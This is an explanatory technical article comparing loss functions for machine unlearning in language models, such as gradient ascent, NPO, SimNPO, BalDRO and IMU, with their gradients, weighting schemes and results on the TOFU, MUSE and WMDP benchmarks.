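# Divergence-based and reweighted losses for unlearning in language models

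## What is a preference-style forgetting loss, and what can be changed in it?

Machine unlearning changes a trained model so that some part of its training data no longer shapes its behaviour. People may ask for their personal data to be erased from a large language model under laws such as the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation. Authors and publishers object to models that reproduce their work, and developers may want to remove knowledge that would help someone build a weapon. Training a new model without the unwanted text would remove its influence, but this is far too expensive to repeat for every request. Researchers therefore fine-tune the existing model briefly, using a loss (the quantity that training reduces) designed to make it forget.

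In unlearning, the forget set contains the prompts and answers whose influence or content should be removed, and the retain set contains other data on which the model's behaviour should not change. *SoK*, a survey by Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), formally defines the aim as finding, among the models that a method can reach, the one whose outputs are closest to those of a model retrained without the forget set.

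Preference-style forgetting losses adapt the training that teaches chat models to favour one answer over another. They treat the forget text as a rejected answer. The best known, negative preference optimization (NPO), dates from 2024, and many later losses keep its basic form and change part of it.

### Gradient ascent

The starting point is the log-likelihood of an answer. Given a prompt x, the model assigns each token of the answer y a probability that depends on the prompt and on the tokens before it. The probability of the whole answer is the product of these, so its logarithm is a sum:

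log p(y|x) = Σ_t log p(y_t | x, y_<t)

A three-token answer with token probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 has probability 0.36 and log-likelihood −1.02. Ordinary training raises this number. Gradient ascent (GA) lowers it on the forget set, by minimizing

L_GA = average over the forget set of log p(y|x)

The name comes from the fact that this climbs the usual training loss instead of descending it.

The logarithm of a token's probability p has no lower bound, so GA never reaches a stopping point, and its push grows as forgetting proceeds. A language model turns a raw score for each candidate token into a probability, and the derivative of log p with respect to the token's own score is 1 − p. A token with probability 0.9 therefore receives a push of 0.1, while a token with probability 0.01 receives 0.99. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives*, trace most of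 GA's damage to this effect. The gradient of log p is the gradient of p divided by p, which gives more weight to low-probability tokens, even though they need no more unlearning.

In *Negative Preference Optimization*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) ran GA on Llama-2-7B-chat. The model's general ability quickly fell to zero, and its answers turned to gibberish. On their smallest forgetting task, forgetting was best at the sixth gradient step and then got worse too. Stopping early would help, but the best step to stop at varied from task to task, with no pattern they could find.

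### From DPO to NPO

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced for aligning chat models with human preferences, works on pairs: for each prompt, a preferred answer and a rejected one. It compares the model in training with a reference model, a frozen copy from before training. Write R_w for the probability of the preferred answer divided by its probability under the reference model, and R_l for the same ratio on the rejected answer. Both ratios equal 1 at the start. The loss is

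L_DPO = −(1/β) · average of log σ(β log R_w − β log R_l)

where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^−t) and β is a positive constant that governs how fast the loss levels off. The factor 1/β is a convention of Zhang and colleagues; the original has none, which changes only the scale.

The gradient update raises the log-likelihood of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one, with both terms multiplied by the same factor, R_l^β / (R_l^β + R_w^β). This factor starts at one half and shrinks as the model learns the preference. Rafailov and colleagues reported that a version without it could cause the model to degenerate, so the factor already stabilized training before anyone used the method for forgetting.

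A forget set supplies rejected answers and no preferred ones. Zhang and colleagues accordingly deleted the preferred term and doubled the scale. With p for the current probability of the forget answer and p_ref for its probability under the reference model, the NPO loss is

L_NPO = (2/β) · average of log(1 + (p/p_ref)^β)

The gradient takes two steps. Set R = p/p_ref. The derivative of log(1 + R^β) with respect to log R is βR^β/(1 + R^β), and multiplying by 2/β removes the β in front. Since p_ref is a constant, a change in log R is a change in log p, and so

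gradient of L_NPO = average of [2p^β / (p^β + p_ref^β)] · gradient of log p(y|x)

The last factor is GA's gradient. NPO is thus GA with a forget weight in front, and that weight equals 1 at the start, when p = p_ref, and falls toward 0 as the answer becomes unlikely. Put differently, NPO behaves like DPO with a preferred answer whose likelihood never moves. How sharply the weight falls depends on β, as some direct calculation shows:

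| Current probability of the answer, relative to the reference model | Weight at β = 0.1 | Weight at β = 0.5 | Weight at β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (start) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1/2 | 0.97 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| 1/10 | 0.89 | 0.48 | 0.18 |
| 1/100 | 0.77 | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| 1/1,000,000 | 0.40 | 0.002 | 0.000002 |

The bottom row is less extreme than it looks, because if each token of a twenty-token answer becomes half as likely, the whole answer becomes about a million times less likely.

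The NPO loss cannot fall below zero, whereas the GA loss has no lower limit. Zhang and colleagues proved that in logistic regression, when the forget examples are nearly unrelated to one another under the theorem's conditions, the parameters move away from their starting point linearly with the number of steps under GA but only logarithmically under NPO. They also showed that NPO turns into GA as β approaches zero. The theorem does not cover language models, for which the evidence that NPO collapses more slowly is experimental.

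### The general form

GA, NPO and most of their descendants fit one template:

L = Σ over forget examples and tokens of w · log p(token) + preferred-answer term + λ · retain term

Here w is the forget weight, treated as a constant when differentiating, and λ sets the strength of the retain term. GA has w = 1 everywhere. NPO computes one w from the whole answer and applies it to every token in that answer. Either of the last two terms may be absent.

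The template leaves six things to decide. One is the unit that receives a weight, which can be an entire answer, as in NPO, or each token separately. Another is how the weight is determined. NPO uses saturation weighting, which gives more weight to what the model still predicts well and less to what it has forgotten. A designer could instead use importance weighting, which gives more weight to the tokens that carry the fact in question, whatever their current probability.

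The reference model is also optional, and SimNPO, a later variant, drops it. Using a reference model requires a second set of predictions on the forget set, and it makes each answer's weight depend on the answer's likelihood relative to its starting value, rather than on its current likelihood alone.

A preferred answer gives the model something to say in place of the forgotten text. It can be a template answer such as "I don't know", or an alternate answer, which is a plausible but different reply written for that prompt. Bringing the preferred answer back in DPO form means that learning it can almost stop the training from suppressing the forget answer. For example, if β is 0.5 and a template answer becomes ten thousand times likelier than it was, the shared weight in the formula drops from 0.5 to about 0.01, even if the forget answer is exactly as likely as before. Such an increase is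 not hard to reach when the template answer starts out very improbable. Zhang and colleagues saw a different side effect in their tests of DPO and of plain training on template answers: the models also tended to profess ignorance on commonsense questions.

The retain term is usually one of two losses. One is the ordinary training loss on retain examples, which keeps their answers likely. The other keeps the model's predictions on retain prompts close to the reference model's by penalizing the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. The size of λ affects forgetting as well as retention. When Zhang and colleagues raised λ from 0 to 2 while forgetting a tenth of their data, both the forgetting score and general performance improved, but between 2 and 5 the forgetting score fell again. They conjecture that the retain term preserves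 sentence patterns while NPO removes the particular facts, so the result looks more like a model that never learned them.

The last thing that can be changed is the divergence behind the loss. The curve log(1 + R^β) came from DPO, but forgetting does not require it. Other curves come from the f-divergences, a family of measures of the gap between two distributions, each defined by a convex function f. FLAT uses f-divergences to unlearn without retain data or a reference model.

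### The benchmarks and their scores

Most tests of these losses use one of three benchmarks. For one of them, *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 invent 200 authors and write 20 question-answer pairs about each. Because the authors do not exist, no pretrained model has learned about them. The experimenter first fine-tunes a model on all 4,000 pairs and then tries to make it forget 2, 10 or 20 authors (1%, 5% or 10% of the data). Since the model learned about the authors only from this fine-tuning, it can be compared exactly with a model fine-tuned on just the remaining pairs, the retain set. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) calls TOFU the field's "de facto testbed".

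Model utility, one of TOFU's two main scores, is the harmonic mean of nine results. These are the probability of the right answer, the overlap between the model's answer and the right one (ROUGE), and a truth ratio, each measured on three sets covering the retained authors, real authors and general world facts. A single low result pulls the harmonic mean down sharply. For example, eight scores of 0.8 and one of 0.05 have an ordinary average of 0.72 but a harmonic mean of 0.30.

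Forget quality is the p-value of a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test that compares the distribution of truth ratios on the forget set in the unlearned model with that in a model trained only on the retain set. The truth ratio for a question is the average probability of five wrong answers divided by the probability of a paraphrase of the right one, all adjusted for length. It is low when the model knows the author. A high p-value means that the test does not detect a difference between the two models, and Zhang and colleagues treat anything above 0.05 as meaningful forgetting.

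A p-value is an awkward score because it depends on the number of questions as well as on the gap between the models, so results on different splits are not comparable. Wang and colleagues report its logarithm. This appears from the values to be the natural logarithm, which would put the 0.05 threshold near −3.0. In their results, a Llama-2-7B model that has undergone no unlearning scores −7.6 on the 1% split and −44.5 on the 10% split.

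Forget quality is also sensitive to the set-up. None of the baselines that Maini and colleagues tested, including GA, exceeded 0.05 on the 1% split. Zhang and colleagues found that only NPO-based methods exceeded it on the 5% split, and that on the 10% split only NPO with a retain term did so while keeping most of the model's utility. They plotted each method at the epoch where its forget quality peaked, which favours methods whose scores fluctuate. Wang and colleagues later trained for five epochs instead of ten, with a KL retain term, and their NPO run on the 5% split with Llama-2-7B had a log p-value of about −10, which is a p-value near 0.00005.

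Because of these problems, Wang and colleagues also report extraction strength (ES), which measures how much of a text can be extracted from the model. ES should be low on forget data and high on retain data. They measure it with both the original wording and a rephrasing to check whether forgetting extends beyond the exact text.

MUSE works with real prose. Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *MUSE*, fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter models on BBC news articles or on the Harry Potter books and then tried to unlearn them. Verbatim memorization is the overlap between the true continuation of a passage and the one the model writes. Knowledge memorization is the overlap between its answers and the right ones to questions about the text, and the same measure on retain data serves as utility. The privacy score asks how well an attacker could pick out forget texts from texts the model never saw,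 relative to the attacker's success against a retrained model. It should be near zero; a large negative value means too little unlearning and a large positive one too much. MUSE also tests larger forget sets and repeated requests, and utility declined under both. The main results on the news articles include these:

| Model (news articles) | Verbatim, forget set | Knowledge, forget set | Privacy score | Knowledge, retain set |
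|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 58.4 | 63.9 | −99.8 | 55.2 |
| Retrained without the forget set | 20.8 | 33.1 | 0.0 | 55.0 |
| GA | 0.0 | 0.0 | 5.2 | 0.0 |
| NPO | 0.0 | 0.0 | 24.4 | 0.0 |
| GA with KL retain term | 27.4 | 50.2 | −96.1 | 44.8 |
| NPO with KL retain term | 26.9 | 49.0 | −95.8 | 45.4 |
| NPO with training on retain data | 1.2 | 54.6 | 105.8 | 40.5 |

On this text, NPO on its own did no better than GA. Lee and colleagues stopped each run at the first epoch whose retain score fell below the retrained model's, so both methods must have gone from a working model to a useless one within a single epoch. NPO's weight did not prevent this collapse. With a KL retain term, the two methods give nearly the same results, while replacing that term with ordinary training on retain data changes NPO's results a great deal. On the Harry Potter books, however, NPO with the KL term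 keeps more utility than GA with the same term (44.6 against 37.2). These results come from old models and a single configuration of each method, but they are reason to check how much of any improvement credited to a new forgetting loss comes from the retain term used with it.

The third benchmark tests knowledge that a model learned in pretraining. For *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) had experts write four-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry, using material that is close to hazardous knowledge but not dangerous to publish. An unlearned model should do badly on these questions, where guessing gives 25%, but keep its accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. The usual procedure is still much the same. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026), for example, uses WMDP's collections of papers and documents as the forget set and Wikitext,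 a collection of encyclopedia text, as the retain set. WMDP tests only whether a model shows the knowledge and does not compare it with a retrained model.

### Two goals that pull apart

That last difference reflects two goals for unlearning, not just a choice of benchmark. The model can be made to behave as though it had never seen the forget set, which Wang and colleagues call influence removal, or to lose every trace of the content, which they call full removal. In MUSE, the retrained model still scores 20.8 and 33.1 on news articles it never saw, because a competent model can guess some of a sentence and some of an answer. A score of zero therefore achieves full removal but overshoots influence removal. It can also leak information, since abnormally low probabilities on one person's records reveal that those records were once in the training data. Influence removal is the better standard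 for privacy erasure. For hazardous knowledge, it matters little what a retrained model would have done, particularly if it could work out the dangerous answer from the remaining data.

Wang and colleagues chose full removal as their goal and judged that the two usually agree. They call one result abnormal. On the 5% split with Llama-2-7B, a token-level version of NPO cut forget-set ES from 0.77 to 0.016, yet forget quality stayed at −32.1, its value before unlearning. Ordinary NPO left a higher ES of 0.076 but had a far better forget quality of about −10. The 10% split with the same model shows a similar reversal. A token-weighted version of GA had an ES of 0.029 and a forget quality of −24.9, against 0.139 and −12.2 for NPO. The disagreement therefore appears in more than one run, and a ranking of losses can depend on which goal the score reflects.

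These benchmarks measure both standards by how the model responds to test prompts, so a low ES or a high forget quality does not establish that the knowledge has left the model's parameters. Ren and colleagues collect evidence that GA and related methods mostly suppress the knowledge. In one study they review, adversarial additions to the prompt recovered 54% of the supposedly forgotten knowledge. In others, the knowledge came back after a little fine-tuning on related but harmless data.

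## How should forgetting effort be divided among examples?

The answers in a forget set differ in length and in how well the model knows them. A loss that weights each answer separately, as NPO does, determines how much effort goes into forgetting each one. Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024) argue in *Simplicity Prevails* that NPO divides this effort badly because of its reference model.

### What the reference model does to the weights

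NPO gives every answer a starting weight of 1, regardless of its length or how well the model has memorized it. Fan and colleagues ran NPO on TOFU's 5% split and found that most weights stayed close to 1 during the first epoch. NPO hardly differs from GA in that period, and it lost more utility in the early epochs than SimNPO, the replacement they propose.

Later the weights differ, but they depend on how far an answer's probability has fallen from its starting value, not on its current value. Write |y| for the number of tokens in an answer and p̄ = p^(1/|y|) for the geometric mean of their probabilities. Suppose two twenty-token answers both have a p̄ of 0.3, but one started at 0.95 and the other has stayed at 0.3. With β = 0.1, NPO gives the first answer a weight of 0.18 and the second a weight of 1. The second answer gets more than five times the weight, even though the model is now equally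 likely to produce either and was much less likely to produce the second to begin with.

Length matters too, because (p/p_ref)^β is the same as (p̄/p̄_ref)^(β|y|). A long answer in effect has a larger β, so it loses its weight after a small drop in probability per token. Before that happens, it gets larger updates, because its gradient is a sum over more tokens. Under strong simplifications, Fan and colleagues estimate that the number of steps NPO needs to forget an answer is inversely proportional to the answer's length.

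They tested both effects on TOFU. NPO's forget quality was 0.58 on the half of the forget set with shorter answers and 0.81 on the half with longer ones. This is weak evidence, since both values are far above 0.05. The experiment on memorization is more convincing. They fine-tuned a model on the retain set and only half of the forget set, then unlearned both halves. NPO ended with a forget quality of 0.00 on the half that the model had memorized and 0.47 on the other. SimNPO scored 0.70 on both, with a model utility of 0.57 against NPO's 0.49. Oddly, the starting model scored only 0.01 on the half it had never seen, so training on the first half had probably changed its answers about the second.

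### SimNPO

Removing the reference model is not as simple as deleting p_ref from NPO's weight. With p_ref = 0 the weight becomes a constant, and the method is GA again. Fan and colleagues instead borrowed from SimPO, a variant of DPO that has no reference model. Where DPO scores an answer by β log(p/p_ref), SimPO uses (β/|y|) log p, which is β log p̄. Putting this score into the NPO loss, together with SimPO's margin γ, gives

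L_SimNPO = −(2/β) · average of log σ(−(β/|y|) log p − γ) = (2/β) · average of log(1 + e^γ p̄^β)

To find the gradient, differentiate with respect to log p̄, which gives 2e^γ p̄^β/(1 + e^γ p̄^β). Since log p̄ is log p divided by |y|, the forget weight is

w = (1/|y|) · 2e^γ p̄^β / (1 + e^γ p̄^β)

The margin γ delays the drop in the weight. With β = 2.5 and γ = 2, for example, the weight stays above half its maximum until p̄ falls to 0.45. In the tests, a larger γ lowered utility, and Fan and colleagues set it to 0 by default.

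The table compares the two weights for a short and a long answer, both starting at p̄ = 0.9, with β = 0.1 for NPO and β = 2.5 and γ = 0 for SimNPO. Both β values are within the ranges Fan and colleagues searched on TOFU.

| p̄ now | NPO, 5 tokens | NPO, 50 tokens | SimNPO, 5 tokens | SimNPO, 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 (start) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.17 | 0.017 |
| 0.5 | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.060 | 0.0060 |
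| 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.00003 | 0.0013 | 0.00013 |

The relative weights within each method matter more than their overall scale, because the learning rate and λ can compensate for the scale. SimNPO gives the short answer ten times the weight of the long one throughout. This weight multiplies a gradient summed over all the tokens, and the long answer has ten times as many, so dividing by length cancels the advantage that long answers have under NPO. By the same rough estimate as before, the number of steps needed to forget an answer no longer depends on its length.

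Dividing by length probably matters more on TOFU than removing the reference model. Before unlearning, the model gives the forget answers an average probability of about 0.99, so the part of SimNPO's weight that depends on p̄ is almost the same for all of them, and the weights differ almost entirely because of length. An ablation supports this. As β approaches 0, SimNPO turns into GA with each answer's log-likelihood divided by its length. Even this version, combined with a retain term, had much better forget quality than GA with the same retain term but no division by length.

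### How SimNPO did in tests

Fan and colleagues first compared NPO and SimNPO on artificial data, where they could control what the model knew. They trained a small GPT-2 model on sequences built from ten symbols. The retain sequences moved mostly among symbols 1 to 3, one group of forget sequences among 4 to 6, and a second group among 7 to 9. They then unlearned the forget sequences for 50 steps and measured how far the model's predictions were from the true transition probabilities. This distance should grow on forget data and stay small on retain data. When the second group's sequences had 5 symbols instead of 20, NPO damaged the model's predictions on retain data more than SimNPO did by the time it reached the retrained model's score on those short sequences. When the model had never seen the second group, NPO left a wider gap than SimNPO between the two forget groups' distances.

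On the standard benchmarks, with older models of 7 billion parameters, the main results were:

| Test | Score | Before unlearning | NPO | SimNPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU, 5% | Forget quality | 0.00 | 0.79 | 0.99 |
| TOFU, 5% | Model utility | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| TOFU, 10% | Forget quality | 0.00 | 0.29 | 0.45 |
| TOFU, 10% | Model utility | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.62 |
| MUSE, news | Knowledge, forget set | 62.9 | 56.9 | 44.8 |
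| MUSE, news | Privacy score | −98.7 | 108.9 | 72.9 |
| MUSE, news | Knowledge, retain set | 54.3 | 37.6 | 39.7 |
| MUSE, books | Knowledge, retain set | 67.0 | 23.7 | 48.3 |
| WMDP | Biosecurity accuracy | 65% | 26% | 26% |
| WMDP | MMLU accuracy | 59% | 44% | 48% |

SimNPO matches or beats NPO in every row. Its higher forget quality on TOFU is weak evidence of an advantage, because the test detects no difference from the retrained model for either method. The clearest gain on TOFU is in utility on the 10% split, where the probability of correct answers about the retained authors was 0.76 after SimNPO and 0.46 after NPO. On the 5% split, the same probability fell from 0.99 to 0.56 with SimNPO and 0.51 with NPO, a large loss that is hard to see from the utility scores of 0.58 and 0.57.

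Both losses brought biosecurity accuracy on WMDP down to about the level of guessing, but they also greatly reduced the model's general ability. RMU, a method that alters the activations in a few layers, left biosecurity accuracy at 32% and MMLU accuracy at 57%.

The comparison on MUSE was also uneven. Fan and colleagues searched over β, λ and γ for SimNPO but ran NPO with the benchmark's own settings. In the original MUSE tests, NPO with a KL retain term kept a score of 44.6 on the books, so the retain term may account for part of the gap between 23.7 and 48.3. The 44.6 alone does not show how much the model forgot, however. On TOFU, Fan and colleagues tuned both methods, searching λ from 0.5 to 1.5 for NPO and from 0.05 to 0.25 for SimNPO. Some difference in range is expected because SimNPO divides by length, which shrinks the forgetting gradient.

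Fan and colleagues also tried to recover the forgotten knowledge by fine-tuning the unlearned models on a fifth of the forget set. SimNPO's forget quality started higher and declined more slowly than NPO's. NPO was more vulnerable when that fifth consisted of the shortest answers, as expected from the criticism about length.

### Does utility drift without a reference model?

The paper that introduced JensUn, a later loss that compares whole next-token distributions, objects that the model's utility drifts under SimNPO because no reference model constrains it. This is plausible, but NPO doesn't penalize the model for moving away from its reference model either. It uses the reference model only to determine when the gradient on a forget answer fades.

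So we should compare how quickly each push fades. A fifty-token answer whose p̄ has fallen from 0.9 to 0.01 is clearly forgotten. NPO with β = 0.1 and SimNPO with β = 2.5 have both in effect stopped pushing on it, and NPO's weight is below one billionth. But with β = 0.5, the lowest value that Fan and colleagues tried on MUSE, SimNPO still pushes with about 19% of its initial weight, so the objection has some force there. NPO has the same weakness on short answers. Its weight is also 0.19 for a five-token answer whose p̄ has fallen equally far. In these cases, the exponent determines how quickly the push fades, whether or not there is a reference model.

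The experiments also do not isolate the effect of removing the reference model. On TOFU's 5% split, the distance from the original model grew at a similar, roughly logarithmic rate under both losses. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that both losses work by moving the model away from its starting point and that some loss of utility is unavoidable, most visibly on WMDP. Only the retain term counteracts that movement, and it can be used with either loss.

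### Weighting for the worst case

NPO and SimNPO each use a fixed formula that looks at one answer at a time. Shao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *BalDRO*, set the weights by comparing answers with one another. They want the whole forget set to reach the forgotten state together, because training that continues for the sake of the stubborn examples damages the model through the easy ones. Their method wraps around an existing forget loss. Let ℓ_i be that loss on example i, high while the model still remembers the answer, and let D be the distribution that gives each of the n examples equal weight. BalDRO minimizes

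the maximum, over all distributions Q with KL(Q‖D) ≤ η, of the average of ℓ_i under Q

This approach gives more weight to the examples with the highest loss, and η limits how far the weights can move from equal. With η = 0, the loss is the ordinary average, and with a large enough η, all the weight goes to the example with the highest loss. The approach comes from distributionally robust optimization, which trains models to do well on the worst plausible mixture of their data.

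Finding the worst Q over the full forget set at every step would be slow, so Shao and colleagues offer two approximations. BalDRO-G simply keeps the half of each batch with the highest loss and ignores the rest. BalDRO-DV replaces the limit η with a penalty, τ times the KL divergence. The best Q for the opponent then has a closed form, with weights proportional to exp(ℓ_i/τ), and substituting it back leaves a smooth loss:

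L = τ log[(1/n) Σ_i exp(ℓ_i/τ)]

The gradient of L is a weighted average of the gradients of the ℓ_i, with weights q_i = exp(ℓ_i/τ) / Σ_j exp(ℓ_j/τ). Both versions add almost no computation.

A lower temperature τ concentrates the weight on the answers with the highest losses. Suppose that NPO runs with β = 0.1 and that (p/p_ref)^β is 1, 1/2, 1/4 and 1/10 for four answers in a batch. Their NPO losses are 13.9, 8.1, 4.5 and 1.9. With τ = 10 the answers receive 44%, 25%, 17% and 13% of the weight, while with τ = 2 the first receives 94%. NPO's own weight, which also favours the first answer, then multiplies these shares. BalDRO therefore adds a second saturation weighting to the one already in the loss. It does not remove the bias that Fan and colleagues describe, because the losses it compares are still measured against the reference model.

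The same τ has a very different effect on SimNPO. With β = 2.5 and γ = 0, SimNPO's loss cannot exceed 0.55, so at τ = 2 a perfectly remembered answer gets only about 1.3 times the weight of a forgotten one. Unless β was much smaller in Shao and colleagues' runs, BalDRO-DV could have changed SimNPO's weights only slightly.

They applied both versions to NPO, SimNPO and SatImp, a loss that weights individual tokens. These are the results on TOFU's 1% split, where the retrained model has a utility of 0.627 and an ES of 0.072:

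| Forget loss | Forget quality | Model utility | ES, forget set |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.77 | 0.578 | 0.098 |
| NPO with BalDRO-G | 0.92 | 0.613 | 0.063 |
| NPO with BalDRO-DV | 0.99 | 0.582 | 0.059 |
| SimNPO | 0.40 | 0.564 | 0.085 |
| SimNPO with BalDRO-G | 0.58 | 0.565 | 0.063 |
| SimNPO with BalDRO-DV | 0.58 | 0.592 | 0.052 |
| SatImp | 0.001 | 0.534 | 0.204 |
| SatImp with BalDRO-G | 0.10 | 0.600 | 0.161 |
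| SatImp with BalDRO-DV | 0.007 | 0.548 | 0.452 |

Forget quality and utility rise in every case. On the 5% split, BalDRO-DV raises forget quality from 0.63 to 0.96 with NPO and from 0.47 to 0.87 with SimNPO. Plain NPO beats plain SimNPO in these results, contrary to what Fan and colleagues found.

The gains on the 1% split are smaller than they appear. That split has only 40 questions, so the distance that the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test measures can change only in steps of 1/40, and forget quality scores of 0.77, 0.92 and 0.99 correspond to neighbouring steps. The gains also depend on tuning. Of the 16 combinations of τ and λ that Shao and colleagues report for NPO with BalDRO-DV, five gave a better forget quality than plain NPO's 0.77, four equalled it and seven fell below it.

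Combining BalDRO-DV with SatImp more than doubled ES, which should have fallen. A possible reason is that BalDRO assumes the answers with high loss are the ones that need more forgetting, and this doesn't hold for SatImp. As the model forgets a token, SatImp's weight on it shrinks to zero, and the token's loss shrinks with it. But the loss is also near zero when the model knows the token perfectly.

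Results on MUSE are mixed. On the news articles, BalDRO-G improved all four of NPO's scores, but modestly. Verbatim memorization, for example, fell from 0.43 to 0.38, compared with 0.20 for the retrained model. With SimNPO on the same articles, BalDRO-DV halved verbatim memorization and raised retained knowledge from 0.41 to 0.46, but it moved the privacy score from −99.9 (far too little unlearning) to +100.4 (far too much). On the books, BalDRO-DV lowered SimNPO's retained knowledge from 0.60 to 0.54.

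The same overshoot appears on TOFU. Shao and colleagues measured how well an attacker could use loss to separate forget answers from unseen ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance. The score was 0.50 for the retrained model, 0.49 for SimNPO, and 0.18 for SimNPO with BalDRO-DV. An attacker who reversed each guess would score 0.82 against the last model, so it is worse at influence removal than SimNPO alone, although Shao and colleagues read the 0.18 as stronger suppression.

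### Weighting by influence

Saturation weighting, in all of these forms, relies on what the model currently outputs. Fan, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *IMU*, a different group from the one behind SimNPO, try to estimate how much each example contributed to what the model learned. They use influence functions, a tool from statistics that approximates the effect of removing one training example without retraining the model. If N is the number of training examples, removing example x would raise the loss on the forget set by about

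(1/N) · g_f · H⁻¹ · g_x

where g_f is the gradient of the loss on the whole forget set, g_x is the gradient on x alone, and H is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how sharply the loss curves. Inverting H for an entire network is not feasible, so IMU computes everything for the last layer only. It also takes H from the forget set, because the method assumes that no retain data are available.

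IMU turns these scores into weights by setting negative scores to zero, taking square roots so that a few extreme examples do not dominate, and dividing by their sum. Scores of 9, 4, 1 and −2 become weights of 1/2, 1/3, 1/6 and 0. The loss is GA with these weights, applied to the last layer. In the main experiments, IMU calculates the weights once, at the start, so they do not shrink as forgetting proceeds, as NPO's do. The loss also has no lower bound.

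The paper's divergence theorem bounds the squared distance that the parameters of a logistic regression model can move in t steps. For GA, the bound is a constant times t². For NPO and IMU, this bound is multiplied by the square of the largest weight. IMU's weights sum to 1, so its bound never exceeds GA's, but reducing the learning rate would shrink the bound in the same way. *IMU* explicitly does not use the result to rank the three methods. The NPO bound is also much looser than the logarithmic rate that Zhang and colleagues proved under their own conditions.

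The main experiments use image classifiers. When the task was to forget one of the ten classes in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures, IMU reduced accuracy on that class to 0.18% and kept 93.4% accuracy on test images of the other nine classes. NPO reached 0.20% and 85.8%, and GA reached 0.48% and 72.4%. Using only the 5% of forget images with the highest scores worked better than using them all. But IMU performed much worse when it also updated earlier layers, so some of its advantage may come from changing so little of the network. The paper acknowledges that the untouched layers may still hold the information.

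Another problem is that the score shrinks as the model becomes certain of the right answer, because the gradient g_x shrinks toward zero. Other things being equal, the best-memorized examples would get the least weight, even though a high score is meant to indicate that the model has fitted an example deeply.

### Facts that appear often in the training data

None of these weights depends on how often the model saw a fact in training. Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach (2025) show in *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally* that this frequency matters. They trained GPT-2 models with 20 to 210 million parameters on 10,000 invented biographies, with one group appearing ten times as often as the rest. They then used GA, SimNPO or training on "I don't know" to make the models unlearn question-answer pairs about either the frequent or the rare people.

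With GA on the smallest model, accuracy on the targeted questions fell below 20% for both frequent and rare people. But when the model had to complete a biography instead of answering a question, its accuracy was about 20 points higher for the frequent people. SimNPO showed a similar pattern. After training on "I don't know", accuracy on biography completion never fell below 98% for either group. Larger models lost the answers to the questions but kept more of the biographies.

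Krishnan and colleagues repeated the test on real facts with OLMo-7B, whose public training data let them count how often the two parts of a fact occurred close together. They compared rare facts about capitals, authors and other subjects with common ones, which were at least a hundred times as frequent. The rare facts disappeared faster for a similar loss of utility. Even when the model stopped giving a common fact in its answers, it could still judge that fact true or false as well as before.

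SimNPO's weight does not correct for frequency, since SimNPO was one of the losses tested. The experiment on biographies suggests that this is because the difference between frequent and rare people hardly showed in the answers from which SimNPO computes its weights. By the end of training, the models answered questions about both groups almost equally well, at around 80%. NPO's weight should do no better, because even if a frequent fact starts with a higher probability, NPO gives it less weight than a rare fact with the same current probability.

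BalDRO could help if common facts keep a high forget loss, which the slower forgetting in OLMo-7B suggests may happen. It would not help once the model no longer answers the forget-set question but can still complete the biography, because the forget loss is then low for both frequent and rare facts. IMU may even make matters worse, because removing one statement of a fact changes little when many others remain. No published work tests either method against fact frequency. Shao and colleagues credit Krishnan and colleagues with a frequency-based weighting scheme, but in their main text the latter measure the effect of frequency and call for methods that account for it. Such a method would need counts from the training corpus, which developers seldom release, or a way to check during unlearning whether the model can still produce the fact in wordings absent from the forget set.

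## Why weight each token separately?

NPO, SimNPO and IMU differ in how much weight they give an answer, but each gives the same weight to every token in it. After some training, the model may have forgotten the name of an author's birthplace but still predict every other word of the sentence. *CALIBURN* (2026) criticizes NPO and SimNPO because their weights cannot adjust the training of a single token. Wang and colleagues had already proposed three losses that give each token its own weight, based on their study of how the gradient of each unlearning loss affects the rest of the model.

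### The G-effect

Their tool is the G-effect (short for gradient effect), which estimates whether a training step on an unlearning loss will make the model better or worse on a given set of data. Let L be the unlearning loss and θ the model's parameters. Let M be the average negative log-likelihood of the data, which is low when the model predicts them well. A gradient step of size η moves the parameters from θ to θ − η∇L, and for a small step

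M(θ − η∇L) ≈ M(θ) − η · (∇M · ∇L)

The G-effect is the dot product ∇M · ∇L. A positive value means that the step lowers M and the model improves on those data, while a negative value means that the model gets worse. A good unlearning loss should therefore have a clearly negative G-effect on the forget set and a G-effect of zero or more on other data. Wang and colleagues compute both values during training and can also break them down by example and by layer.

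For GA, the G-effect on the forget set is negative because the GA loss is −M on that set, which makes the dot product minus the squared length of the gradient. On other data, the G-effect depends on the angle between that data's gradient and the forget set's gradient. If ordinary training on the two sets would move the parameters in similar directions, GA worsens performance on both.

The G-effect also explains why a designer might weight tokens separately. The gradient of the loss is a sum over tokens, so the G-effect is too, and each token's forget weight multiplies its contribution. Suppose one token contributes −4 on the forget set and −1 on the retain set, while another contributes −1 and −5. With equal weights, the totals are −5 and −6. Reducing the second token's weight to 0.1 changes them to −4.1 and −1.5, which gives up 18% of the forgetting but avoids 75% of the damage. A single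 weight on the whole answer scales both totals by the same factor, so it can't make this trade.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge two limitations. The first is that the G-effect ignores curvature. The next term in the approximation is (η²/2) · ∇Lᵀ H ∇L, where H is the matrix of second derivatives of M. It can outweigh the first term when the loss surface curves sharply. One reason to expect this in unlearning comes from *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), which analyses the part of DPO that lowers the probability of rejected answers and finds that its effects grow fastest along the directions of highest curvature. The G-effect may therefore be least accurate for the losses that do the most damage.

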